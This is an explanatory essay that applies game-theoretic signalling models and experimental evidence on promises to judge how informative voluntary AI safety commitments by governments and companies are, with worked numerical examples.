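# Cheap Talk and Costly Signals in AI Governance Commitments

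## What it means for an AI commitment to carry information

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made many public promises about how they will handle the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments endorse declarations at international summits, while companies sign pledges at a government's request and write their own safety policies. All of these are commitments, meaning public statements by a government or company that it will or will not do something, whether or not the statement is legally binding.

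Most of these commitments are voluntary, and for the most advanced systems there is often little else to rely on. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the promises of leading AI laboratories. It includes these promises, despite their weak design, because Rost regards them as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. An official or investor trying to predict how a developer will behave therefore has to decide how much its signature on a commitment should change that prediction.

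### The kinds of commitment

*The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) sorts AI initiatives into principles, binding laws, voluntary codes of conduct, frameworks and technical standards. Sorting them by who promises what to whom is more useful for predicting conduct, and it gives four kinds.

Governments usually make general promises to one another in summit declarations, while company pledges to governments tend to be more specific. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), for example, lists eight undertakings, including security testing before release (partly by independent experts), protection of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and a way to tell users when content is AI-generated. Summits can produce both kinds of commitment. *India’s AI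 Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, separately from the declaration, companies at the 2026 summit agreed to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its most capable models and on what it will do if they prove dangerous. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn such practices into legal requirements, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Binding law is the fourth kind of commitment, and the European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious example. Binding rules do not always carry a penalty for breaking them. Csernatoni describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty of its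 sort, but notes that it lacks a robust mechanism for reporting and enforcing compliance.

Six events supply most of the evidence:

- July 2023, Washington: seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted safeguards brokered by the Biden administration, as the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023); eight more companies followed in September.
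- November 2023, Bletchley Park: 28 countries and the European Union, with the United States, the United Kingdom and China among them, agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most capable models, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published.
- May 2024, Seoul: 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and to withhold a model altogether if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).
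- February 2025, Paris: the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, as Business Recorder reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).
- February 2026, New Delhi: 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on the impact of AI, and the number soon rose to 91, according to IANS, an Indian news agency, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
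- September 2026, Washington: President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

### Signers, observers and types

The signer is the government or company that makes a commitment. The observer is anyone who sees the commitment and has to judge what the signer will do, such as a regulator, a rival government or a member of the public. The observer most wants to know the signer's type, meaning what the signer is really like in the respect that matters, such as how much revenue a company would give up for safety. The signer knows its type far better than outsiders do.

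CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that private firms lead much of AI innovation and that their motivations may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. Governments also have hidden qualities, or types. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is ahead in developing powerful AI and wants to convince a rival that it would not use its lead to override the rival's sovereignty. The hidden quality is the leading state's restraint, and the rival may attack early if it cannot detect it.

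A simple model has only two types of signer. A sincere signer intends to do what the commitment describes even when that becomes expensive, and an insincere one does not. Real signers fall somewhere between, and the same company can be sincere about one promise but not another. For example, it might intend to label AI-generated images but not to hold back a profitable model.

Game theorists study this situation as a signalling game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the standard order of play. Chance determines the sender's type, and the sender learns it and picks a message. The receiver then sees the message, but not the type, and decides how to respond. Here the message is the decision to sign or not.

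Signers separate when different types act differently, so that the act reveals the type, and they pool when all types act the same way. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who demonstrate ability through the quality of their work. When they pool, the receiver gives everyone the average assessment the receiver already held, so the signal carries no information. The model also allows for partial pooling, between these extremes, in which only some of the weaker senders imitate the stronger ones. This is probably the more realistic picture of a list of corporate signatures.

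The likelihood ratio measures how close a case is to either extreme. It is the probability that a sincere signer would make the commitment divided by the probability that an insincere one would. A commitment is evidence of sincerity only if the ratio is above 1, meaning that a sincere signer is more likely to make it than an insincere one. At a ratio of 1, the commitment is not evidence either way. How demanding the promise sounds and how important the signer is matter only to the extent that they affect the ratio. If companies with something to hide are the keenest to sign, the ratio can fall below 1, in which case signing is evidence of insincerity.

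### A worked example

Suppose that of 100 AI companies, 50 are sincere and 50 are not. An observer who knows only this would give any one company a 50% chance of being sincere. A government then asks all 100 to sign a safety pledge. Every sincere company signs, and so do 90% of the insincere ones, since signing is easy and abstaining looks bad. The government collects 95 signatures, 50 from sincere companies and 45 from insincere ones. The chance that a given signer is sincere is therefore 50 out of 95, or about 53%, which is three percentage points higher than the observer's estimate before the pledge.

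Now suppose something about the pledge deters insincere companies, and only 10% of them sign. Of the 55 signatories, 50 are sincere, so the chance that a signatory is sincere rises to about 91%.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, in the first case and 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, in the second. The table adds two more cases.

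| Insincere companies that sign | Total signatures | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a signer is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 95 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50% | 75 | 2 | 67% |
| 10% | 55 | 10 | 91% |

In this example, the longest list of signatures is the least informative. The observer's starting estimate also matters. If only 10 of the 100 companies are sincere, and all 10 sign along with 10% of the other 90, the signers are 10 sincere companies and 9 insincere ones. Even with a likelihood ratio of 10, a signature raises the observer's estimate that a company is sincere from 10% to only about 53%.

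Refusals carry information by the same rule. If every sincere company signs, a refusal proves insincerity. But suppose that 10% of the sincere companies refuse, perhaps because they object to the drafting, while 90% of the insincere ones still sign. There are then 45 sincere and 45 insincere signers, and the ten refusals are also evenly split, so an observer learns nothing about a company's sincerity from whether it signs. What a refusal reveals can therefore depend on the motive for it, which makes the American and British absence from the Paris declaration hard to interpret.

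When a company signs several pledges, the later signatures may add little or no evidence that it is sincere. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM all signed both the 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul commitments. If each insincere company decided independently each time, with a 90% chance of signing, 81% of them would sign both pledges, and the estimated chance that a double signer is sincere would rise to 55%. If instead the same 45 insincere companies sign every pledge a government proposes, the estimate stays at 53%.

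In practice, observers cannot see types, so they have to estimate these percentages from features of the commitment. One such feature is how difficult it is to send a signal successfully without performing the action that goes with it, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "fakeability".

The wording of a commitment gives some indication of whether it carries information. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, the endorsers "take note of" a series of charters, platforms and guiding principles, most of which the text describes as voluntary. It is hard to name an act that would break such a promise, so a government with no plans at all could endorse it as easily as an enthusiastic one. This looks very much like pooling, and the list of endorsers fits that reading, since it includes the United States,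 China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

The Seoul commitments are more exacting, since anyone can see whether a company has published a framework by the agreed date. But under the full text, in AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. Both an insincere company and a sincere one that expects the science to change could sign with that clause in mind, so the clause alone does not help an observer tell them apart.

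### Selection and constraint

Counting signatures and kept promises does not separate whether a commitment reveals what the signer will do from whether it changes what the signer will do.

If companies that signed a pledge later behave better than companies that did not, one possible reason is selection, meaning that the companies that already intended to behave well were the ones that signed. The other is constraint, meaning that signing changed their conduct, for example by creating a penalty for backing out or by giving safety staff a text to cite in internal arguments. Both may operate at once.

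A second invented example shows how easily selection and constraint can be confused. Of 100 companies, 50 would test their models thoroughly with or without a pledge. Under pure selection, those 50 sign and the others don't. Every signer tests and no other company does, but the number of companies that test is still 50. Under pure constraint, 50 companies sign for reasons unrelated to their testing plans. Half of them would have tested anyway, and the pledge causes the other half to test. Every signer tests, as do 25 of the companies that did not sign, so the total rises to 75. Because all signers test in both cases, looking only at signers cannot distinguish the two. Comparing signers with non-signers is misleading, because the gap is wider in the case where the pledge had no effect.

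Separating the two requires estimating what signers would have done without the commitment, and their earlier conduct is the obvious place to start. The Seoul press release required companies to publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", and in the same document an OpenAI executive mentioned the framework her company had adopted the year before. That framework's existence is therefore not evidence that Seoul constrained OpenAI. The 12 frameworks that companies published or updated in 2025 raise the same problem. Some may have resulted from the Seoul promise, and others from plans the companies already had or from approaching legislation.

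An observer who only wants to forecast a company's behavior can use a commitment that either reveals whether the company is sincere or constrains what it does. For instance, a law with heavy penalties may lead sincere and insincere companies alike to comply, which makes their compliance predictable even though it doesn't reveal which companies are sincere. But a government deciding whether to seek more signatures needs to know in particular whether signing constrains companies.

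Governments tend to present each new signature as progress. When Apple joined the White House pledges in July 2024, the fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the step as "further cementing" them. That may be right in terms of constraint, since a company that signs reluctantly may still feel bound afterwards. But recruiting reluctant companies weakens selection. It moves a pledge from the row in the table above where 10% of insincere companies sign towards the row where 90% do, which makes the signatures of sincere companies less informative.

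## When a costless statement informs and when it does not

In the worked example, 90% of the insincere companies signed because signing was easy. Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that costs nothing to make and carries no penalty if it proves false. Many summit declarations come close to that. Such statements can still inform if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, even when the speaker would lie whenever it was advantageous.

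### A sender, a receiver and a gap between them

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the signalling game described earlier for the case where messages are costless and the receiver's response affects both sender and receiver.

Suppose the sender is an AI developer that privately knows how safe its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The receiver is a regulator that decides how freely the developer may release the model, also from 0 to 1. The regulator wants the freedom to match the safety, so that a model at 0.40 gets 0.40. The developer wants slightly more, by an amount b that both sides know. In the standard case, the regulator starts out thinking every level of safety is equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom granted and the freedom it wanted.

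Exact reports cannot be credible here. If b is 0.05 and the regulator believes any number it hears, a developer at 0.40 will report 0.45. If the regulator learns to subtract 0.05, the developer will report 0.50, and so on. A small number of broad categories can be credible, because the next category up may exaggerate so much that the developer prefers to tell the truth.

When a developer reports a category, the regulator acts on the category's midpoint. A developer exactly at the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between reporting one or the other, so the action it wants, the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower category has width w and the upper one width v, the halfway point is (v − w)/4 above the boundary. Setting this equal to b gives v = w + 4b, so each category is 4b wider than the one below it.

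With N categories, these extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. This total must be less than 1, because the whole scale has length 1 and the lowest category needs some width of its own. At b = 0.05, the total is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. Their widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with cut points near 0.13 and 0.47. The developer at 0.40 would like the regulator to choose 0.45. The developer reports honestly because the regulator then chooses 0.30, which is closer to 0.45 than the 0.73 it would choose if the developer claimed the top category.

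The table shows the most that talk can achieve for several values of b. The last column gives the reduction in the regulator's expected squared error.

| Gap b | Most categories possible | Cut points | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

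The general result is that senders report only a category. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

### Why the wording turns vague

As interests diverge, the categories become fewer and wider, until at b = 0.25 only one remains and the message conveys no information. The model therefore predicts vague wording from a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. The listener would not believe a more precise statement, because the speaker would have a reason to distort it.

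The categories are also widest at the end towards which the sender wants to exaggerate. At b = 0.05, "safe" covers more than half the scale, while "dangerous" covers about an eighth of it. A regulator therefore learns more from a developer's admission that its model is dangerous than from a reassurance that it is safe.

Vague wording in a summit text, such as the Paris declaration's reference to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, is at most weak evidence that a particular signer's interests diverge from those of its audience. Dozens of governments have to agree on each text, and that alone would push the drafters towards phrases nobody objects to. The model also assumes that regulators know b, the size of the divergence, but they rarely do.

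### When talk is enough

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a statement about a hidden fact self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Their example is a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. If each kind of applicant prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the employer the truth. If both kinds want the demanding job because it pays better, both claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing. Most safety pledges look like the second case, since careful and careless developers both want regulators to think them careful.

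In theory, cheap talk can fail to inform even when nobody has a reason to lie. Every cheap-talk game has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker therefore has no reason to make them meaningful. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd among people who share a language and have no motive to deceive. In their view, listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

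Talk about plans works best when the parties mainly need to coordinate. If two companies want their labels for AI-generated images to be compatible, one can announce its format and the other can safely adopt it. The announcement is self-signalling and also what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed has an incentive to follow through. Talk is less effective when interests conflict. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk helped them coordinate, but not completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

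Having several audiences can make a speaker more honest or less. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a speaker who would lie to each of two audiences in private may be honest when addressing them together. Suppose a developer wants investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is modest. If the model is powerful, the developer gains 3 by convincing investors of this and loses 1 by convincing regulators. If the model is modest, the developer gains 3 by convincing regulators of this and loses 1 by convincing investors. In private, the developer would lie to regulators about a powerful model and to investors about a modest one, but telling the truth in public leaves it 2 better off in either case. If the gain from regulators fell from 3 to 0.5, a developer with a modest model would call it powerful in public too.

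A second audience can also ruin communication that would have been honest in private. In Farrell and Gibbons's example, heads of state who had to negotiate entirely in public could play to voters at home and reduce a summit to posturing. A declaration written for publication carries the same risk.

### An offer to slow down if rivals do

Suppose a developer says it will slow down if its rivals do. That offer may not be credible, even if the developer would be better off with everyone moving slowly. The economist Robert Aumann explained why in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a version of the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is safer acting alone. Applied to two AI developers, the game has the following payoffs, with the first developer's payoff listed first.

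| | Second slows down | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First slows down | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| First races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A developer that expects its rival to slow down should do the same, because it then gets 9 instead of 8, so an offer to slow down is self-committing. But a developer that has already decided to race also wants its rival to slow down, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of developer make the offer, so in Aumann's words an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

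With these payoffs, slowing down is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will also slow down is above 7/8. A developer that starts at 50% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7 to reach that threshold. If sincere and insincere rivals offer to slow down equally often, the offer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the developer's estimate at 50%.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. They also consider a repeated version in which one of two competing firms says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm gains from its rival's restraint for at least one period even if it cheats, so Aumann's objection still applies. It would fail if retaliation left a cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if it had never made the offer.

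Another way to answer the objection is to ensure that nobody gains from making a false offer. Columbia University's *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, describes a group hunt that succeeds only if everyone takes part. Each person privately knows how much effort hunting would take them and votes yes or no beforehand. Someone for whom the effort is too great gains nothing by voting yes, because the hunt fails when they stay at home, so people vote honestly. Commercial AI development rarely works like this, since a developer that keeps going while others stop usually gains customers.

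If the payoff from racing against a slower rival were 10 instead of 8, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The offer would then not even be self-committing.

### Costless promises in the laboratory

People keep costless promises more often than this theory suggests. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, covered 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that players cooperated substantially more when they could communicate. Meeting and talking raises cooperation by around 40 percentage points on average.

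Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument with 252 participants in Barcelona. In each round, one member of an anonymous pair marked a form saying which move they intended to play. In the stag hunt, senders who announced the cooperative move played it 94% of the time. Overall, players chose that move 91% of the time, compared with 35% when no messages were allowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders announced cooperation, but only about 10% of them then cooperated.

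Charness's data also show that messages did little to distinguish senders who cooperated from those who did not. In the prisoner's dilemma, 78% of the senders who cooperated had announced that they would, as had 79% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1. In the stag hunt, the figures were 99% and 63%, a ratio of about 1.6. Messages in that game were valuable mainly because they changed what people did (constraint), and much less because they revealed who had meant to cooperate all along (selection).

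The order of events mattered too. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, only 57% of those who announced cooperation had chosen to cooperate, and the rate ranged from very low to 100% across groups. A developer that signs contracts for its next training run before offering to slow down is closer to this version of the game.

Free-form promises increased cooperation in an experiment reported in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006). Player A could walk away, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If trusted, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or the gamble had failed. When B could first send A a written message, the share of Bs who cooperated rose from 44% to 67%. In a version where walking away paid $7 each,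 it rose from 25% to 49%.

Of the 48 Bs who made a promise, 38 cooperated, compared with 14 of the 43 who did not. Because the Bs chose whether to promise, this comparison mixes the effect of promising with existing differences between the two groups. But the overall rise in cooperation suggests that the chance to make promises changed some people's behaviour. The promises were also informative. Of the Bs who cooperated, 73% had made a promise, compared with 26% of those who did not cooperate, a likelihood ratio of almost 3.

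The temptation to cheat was about as strong here as in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where cheating raised a player's payoff from 90 to 120. The results probably differed partly because B had nothing to fear from A, whereas a player who cooperated alone in the prisoner's dilemma was left with 10. People may also be more likely to keep a promise they write in their own words than one they make by ticking a box. Competing developers are tempted to cheat and also fear being cheated, so the prisoner's dilemma result is probably the better guide to how they would behave.

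Listeners can also put too much trust in what they are told. *I Cannot Cheat on You after We Talk* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2015) describes an experiment in which an investor could send up to $6 to a partner, who received three times that amount and decided how much to return. After an online chat about the game, investors expected about $7.40 back and received about $5.10. Face-to-face conversation narrowed the gap, with investors expecting $8.40 and receiving $7.60. When chat was restricted to unrelated topics, partners returned about as much as they did with no communication.

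### From students to companies and states

Why people keep such promises affects how far the results carry over. Charness and Dufwenberg propose that people keep them to avoid the guilt of falling short of what they think others expect. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment with stronger anonymity. The results were statistically indistinguishable, so concern about what the experimenter might think does not seem to be the cause. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, Vanberg (2008) ran an experiment to separate guilt about expectations from attachment to the promise itself, and concluded that people care about keeping their word for its own sake.

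If Vanberg is right, a new chief executive or president who never made the promise lacks the motive that kept these participants honest. On the guilt account, a successor might feel bound, but only if outsiders still expect the promise to be kept and the successor minds disappointing them. Either motive may be weaker in an organisation even without a change of leader, because the person who makes a promise is often not the one who later decides whether to release a model. Laboratory evidence on groups is consistent with this. In a meta-analysis of 212 results, Balliet and Van Lange found that trust in the other side predicted cooperation less strongly between groups than between individuals.

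Charness and Dufwenberg's participants also had less at stake. They earned about $16 each for an hour's work, and their payoffs did not change between the promise and the choice. An AI developer may have to keep its promise years later, after a rival's release or a funding shortfall has changed how much it would lose by holding back. A promise that is self-committing when the company makes it may no longer be so when it falls due. In the payoff table above, raising the reward for racing alone from 8 to 10 is enough to cause this, because it turns the stag hunt into the prisoner's dilemma. Charness's senders kept 94% of their cooperative messages in the stag hunt and 10% in the prisoner's dilemma.

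## How cost makes a commitment believable

An insincere company can make a costless promise as easily as a sincere one, so an obvious remedy is to make promises costly. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when that helps, using the example of employers who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them.

In his example, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant 0.5, counting effort as well as money. If employers require 1.5 units, the extra wage of 1 covers the cost for more productive applicants (0.75) but not for the others (1.5). Employers can then use education to identify the more productive applicants, even though education does not raise productivity in this example.

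Suppose a government will give a $5 million contract to any AI company it believes to be careful, and it treats submitting to audits as proof. The audits cost a careful company $2 million, mostly in staff time. They cost a careless one $9 million, because it has to repair or hide what the auditors would find. The careful company gains $3 million by taking part, while the careless one stays away because it would lose $4 million.

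Suppose the government instead asks for a flat fee of $4 million. Each company gains $1 million by paying, so both pay. They spend $8 million between them, compared with $2 million under the audit regime, and the government learns nothing. If it noticed this and stopped rewarding the fee, neither would pay, and it would still learn nothing. The government learns from the difference in cost between the two companies, not from the size of the cost.

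A difference in cost is necessary but may not be enough. The value of the contract also has to lie between the two costs, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Requirement | Cost to careful company | Cost to careless company | Who complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit regime | $2m | $9m | Careful only |
| Flat fee | $4m | $4m | Both |
| Light audit | $1m | $3m | Both |
| Very strict audit | $6m | $20m | Neither |

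The cost of a signal can also depend on a quality other than the one it is meant to show. Spence notes that a characteristic may be informative for some jobs and not for others. An expensive AI testing laboratory may distinguish rich companies from poor ones but reveal little about which would delay a dangerous product.

An uninformative requirement can persist for a long time. If employers assume the worst of anyone without a qualification, and the qualification is easy enough to get, everyone gets it. Safety frameworks could become similarly uninformative if every large developer publishes one because not having one looks bad.

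### Four ways of paying

Political scientists adapted Spence's idea to states that want rivals to believe their threats. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it creates a penalty it will suffer only if it fails to follow through, for example by making a threat in front of its own voters.

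Tying hands fits Spence's condition well because only an insincere signer expects to incur the penalty for breaking its word. A sunk cost is closer to the flat fee, since it is the same for both types. It can still separate them if the sincere type gains more from winning the observer's trust. If the contract in the example were worth $5 million to the careful company but only $3 million to the careless one, a $4 million fee would keep the careless one out.

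In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Real signals often mix the two, which makes bluffing possible. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation costs money whatever the outcome, but also makes fighting more attractive later by raising the chance of winning a war.

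Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more kinds of cost by classifying costs according to when the signer incurs them and whether the amount depends on the signer's actions.

| | Same cost whatever the signer does | Cost depends on whether the signer follows through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid when signalling | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

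If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Unlike sunk costs, installments depend on the signer continuing to pay, so a promise to fund a safety team for ten years may itself need a penalty for breaking it.

A signer pays a reducible cost up front and recovers some or all of it by following through. Quek's examples include bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but make a war less costly if the state carries out its threat to fight. The equivalent for an AI company would be a deposit that it gets back if it keeps its promise. As with tied hands, only a company that breaks its promise ends up paying, but with a deposit observers don't have to wonder whether anyone will collect the penalty later.

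### How people read the four costs

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

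| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and strongly tied hands made the threat more believable than a costless one. For installment costs, the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could easily be due to chance, perhaps because participants discounted future payments. At the low level, only reducible costs made the threat more believable.

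In the other three rows, a low cost was no more convincing than none. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a stronger one. By the same logic, a developer that spends a token amount on safety might gain no more trust than one that only makes a statement.

Comparisons between the rows are less reliable than comparisons within them. When the cost is 0, all four kinds of signal are equally uninformative, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have affected the answers. Because the experiments measured what bystanders believed about a threat, they cannot show whether senders who incur such costs are more likely to keep their word, or whether promises of restraint work in the same way.

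### Testing the AI examples

CSET applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023). The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands and reducible costs, but not sunk and installment costs, which the sender incurs even if it keeps its word. The table compares CSET's examples with Spence's condition.

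| Kind of cost | CSET's examples | When an insincere signer would pay more |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models | If others can recognise a breach and will punish it |
| Sunk | Licensing and registration requirements, large investments in testing facilities | If careless developers find the requirements harder to meet |
| Installment | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting tools for chips in data centres | If the signer has something to hide |
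| Reducible | More interpretable models, work on standards, alternative design principles | If it recovers the cost only by keeping its promise |

Policy statements and votes often carry too little cost to be believable. A government bears no cost when it votes for a text, so any cost has to come later, when someone notices a breach and objects. The New Delhi declaration contains almost nothing that a government could breach, so a vote for such a text is cheap talk, even though CSET lists votes under tied hands. A company's public commitment to test every model before release is more believable, because a journalist or former employee could point to a model it had not tested.

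Testing facilities are expensive, but a careless developer also wants to know whether its products work. Unless a facility is useful almost only for safety, the spending may be closer to a flat fee, which careful and careless developers pay alike. How well a licence distinguishes between them depends on its conditions. A registration form costs everyone about the same, while a licence that requires a working safety process costs more for a company that doesn't already have one.

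Chip accounting is probably the strongest example in the table. Tools that track how a data centre uses its chips are a nuisance to an honest operator but a serious problem for one planning a secret training run. The difference comes mostly from what the tools would reveal, and very little from their price.

Interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine, are harder to classify. If interpretability makes a product easier to debug and sell, the developer recovers its investment whether or not it keeps its safety promises. The investment counts as an informative reducible cost only if recovering it depends on keeping those promises.

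Observers can also misjudge what a signal costs. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see the costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries. A government that considers a public reversal humiliating could therefore put too much trust in a company that thinks its customers will not notice one.

### When breaking a promise does not pay

Tied hands work only if the expected penalty is large enough. Suppose a company has promised to test a model for six months before releasing it, but could earn an extra G by releasing it early. If it breaks the promise, others detect the breach with probability p, and the company then pays a total penalty P. Breaking the promise gains the company G − pP on average, so it has nothing to gain when pP ≥ G, which is the deterrence condition.

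The penalty P includes fines, cancelled contracts, staff resignations and the loss of trust in the company's next promise. The loss of trust may be especially important in AI. Spence studied job applicants, who appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and he treated signalling costs as a substitute for one. A few large AI developers repeatedly make promises to the same governments and customers, so they have more reputation to lose.

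Suppose a company would gain $50 million by breaking a promise not to release a model early. If caught, it would face a $20 million fine and $80 million in damage to its reputation. At a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $40 million, so the company breaks its promise. It keeps the promise if the chance is at least 50%. The fine alone would not be enough even if detection were certain. If competition raises the gain to $200 million, the full $100 million penalty is not enough either.

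Vague wording lowers both parts of the expected penalty. If nobody can say what counts as a breach, p is close to zero, and customers have no clear reason to punish the company.

The penalty also affects who signs. Suppose, as in the audit example, that winning the government's trust is worth $5 million, and consider an insincere company that profits from careless conduct. It can sign and keep the promise, sign and break it, or refuse to sign and carry on as before. The table shows its payoff from each choice in millions of dollars.

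| Gain from careless conduct | Expected penalty | Sign and keep | Sign and break | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 | Sign and break |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | Refuse |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | Sign and break |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Sign and keep |

A company that would be careful anyway signs in every row. In the second row, the penalty is too small to satisfy the deterrence condition but larger than the $5 million that signing brings. The insincere company therefore refuses to sign, so a signature shows that a company is sincere (selection). In the fourth row, the insincere company signs and behaves well (constraint), so an observer can rely on the promise without learning whether the signer is sincere.

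### Do audiences punish broken promises?

Where no law sets a penalty, P consists mainly of lost reputation and its consequences. The closest evidence concerns audience costs, the political damage that leaders suffer at home when they make a threat and then back down.

History is a poor guide to the size of these costs. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) explains that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid empty threats, so the threats they do abandon tend to be those with a light penalty. Survey experiments avoid this problem by telling some respondents, chosen at random, that a leader made a threat and backed down, and telling the others that the leader stayed out altogether. The audience cost is the difference in approval between the two groups.

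Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments of this kind and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. The costs were larger when the leader escalated further before backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz did not compare these costs with the political cost of going to war. In the terms used above, Tomz showed that P is greater than zero, but deterrence depends on whether pP is at least G.

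The evidence from real crises is weaker. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them. One reason is that leaders consider unambiguous threats imprudent and seldom make them. Another, according to Snyder and Borghard, is that the public cares about the country's reputation and honour largely regardless of whether the leader has made an explicit threat. Marc Trachtenberg, cited by Quek, examined a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs mattered much in any of them.

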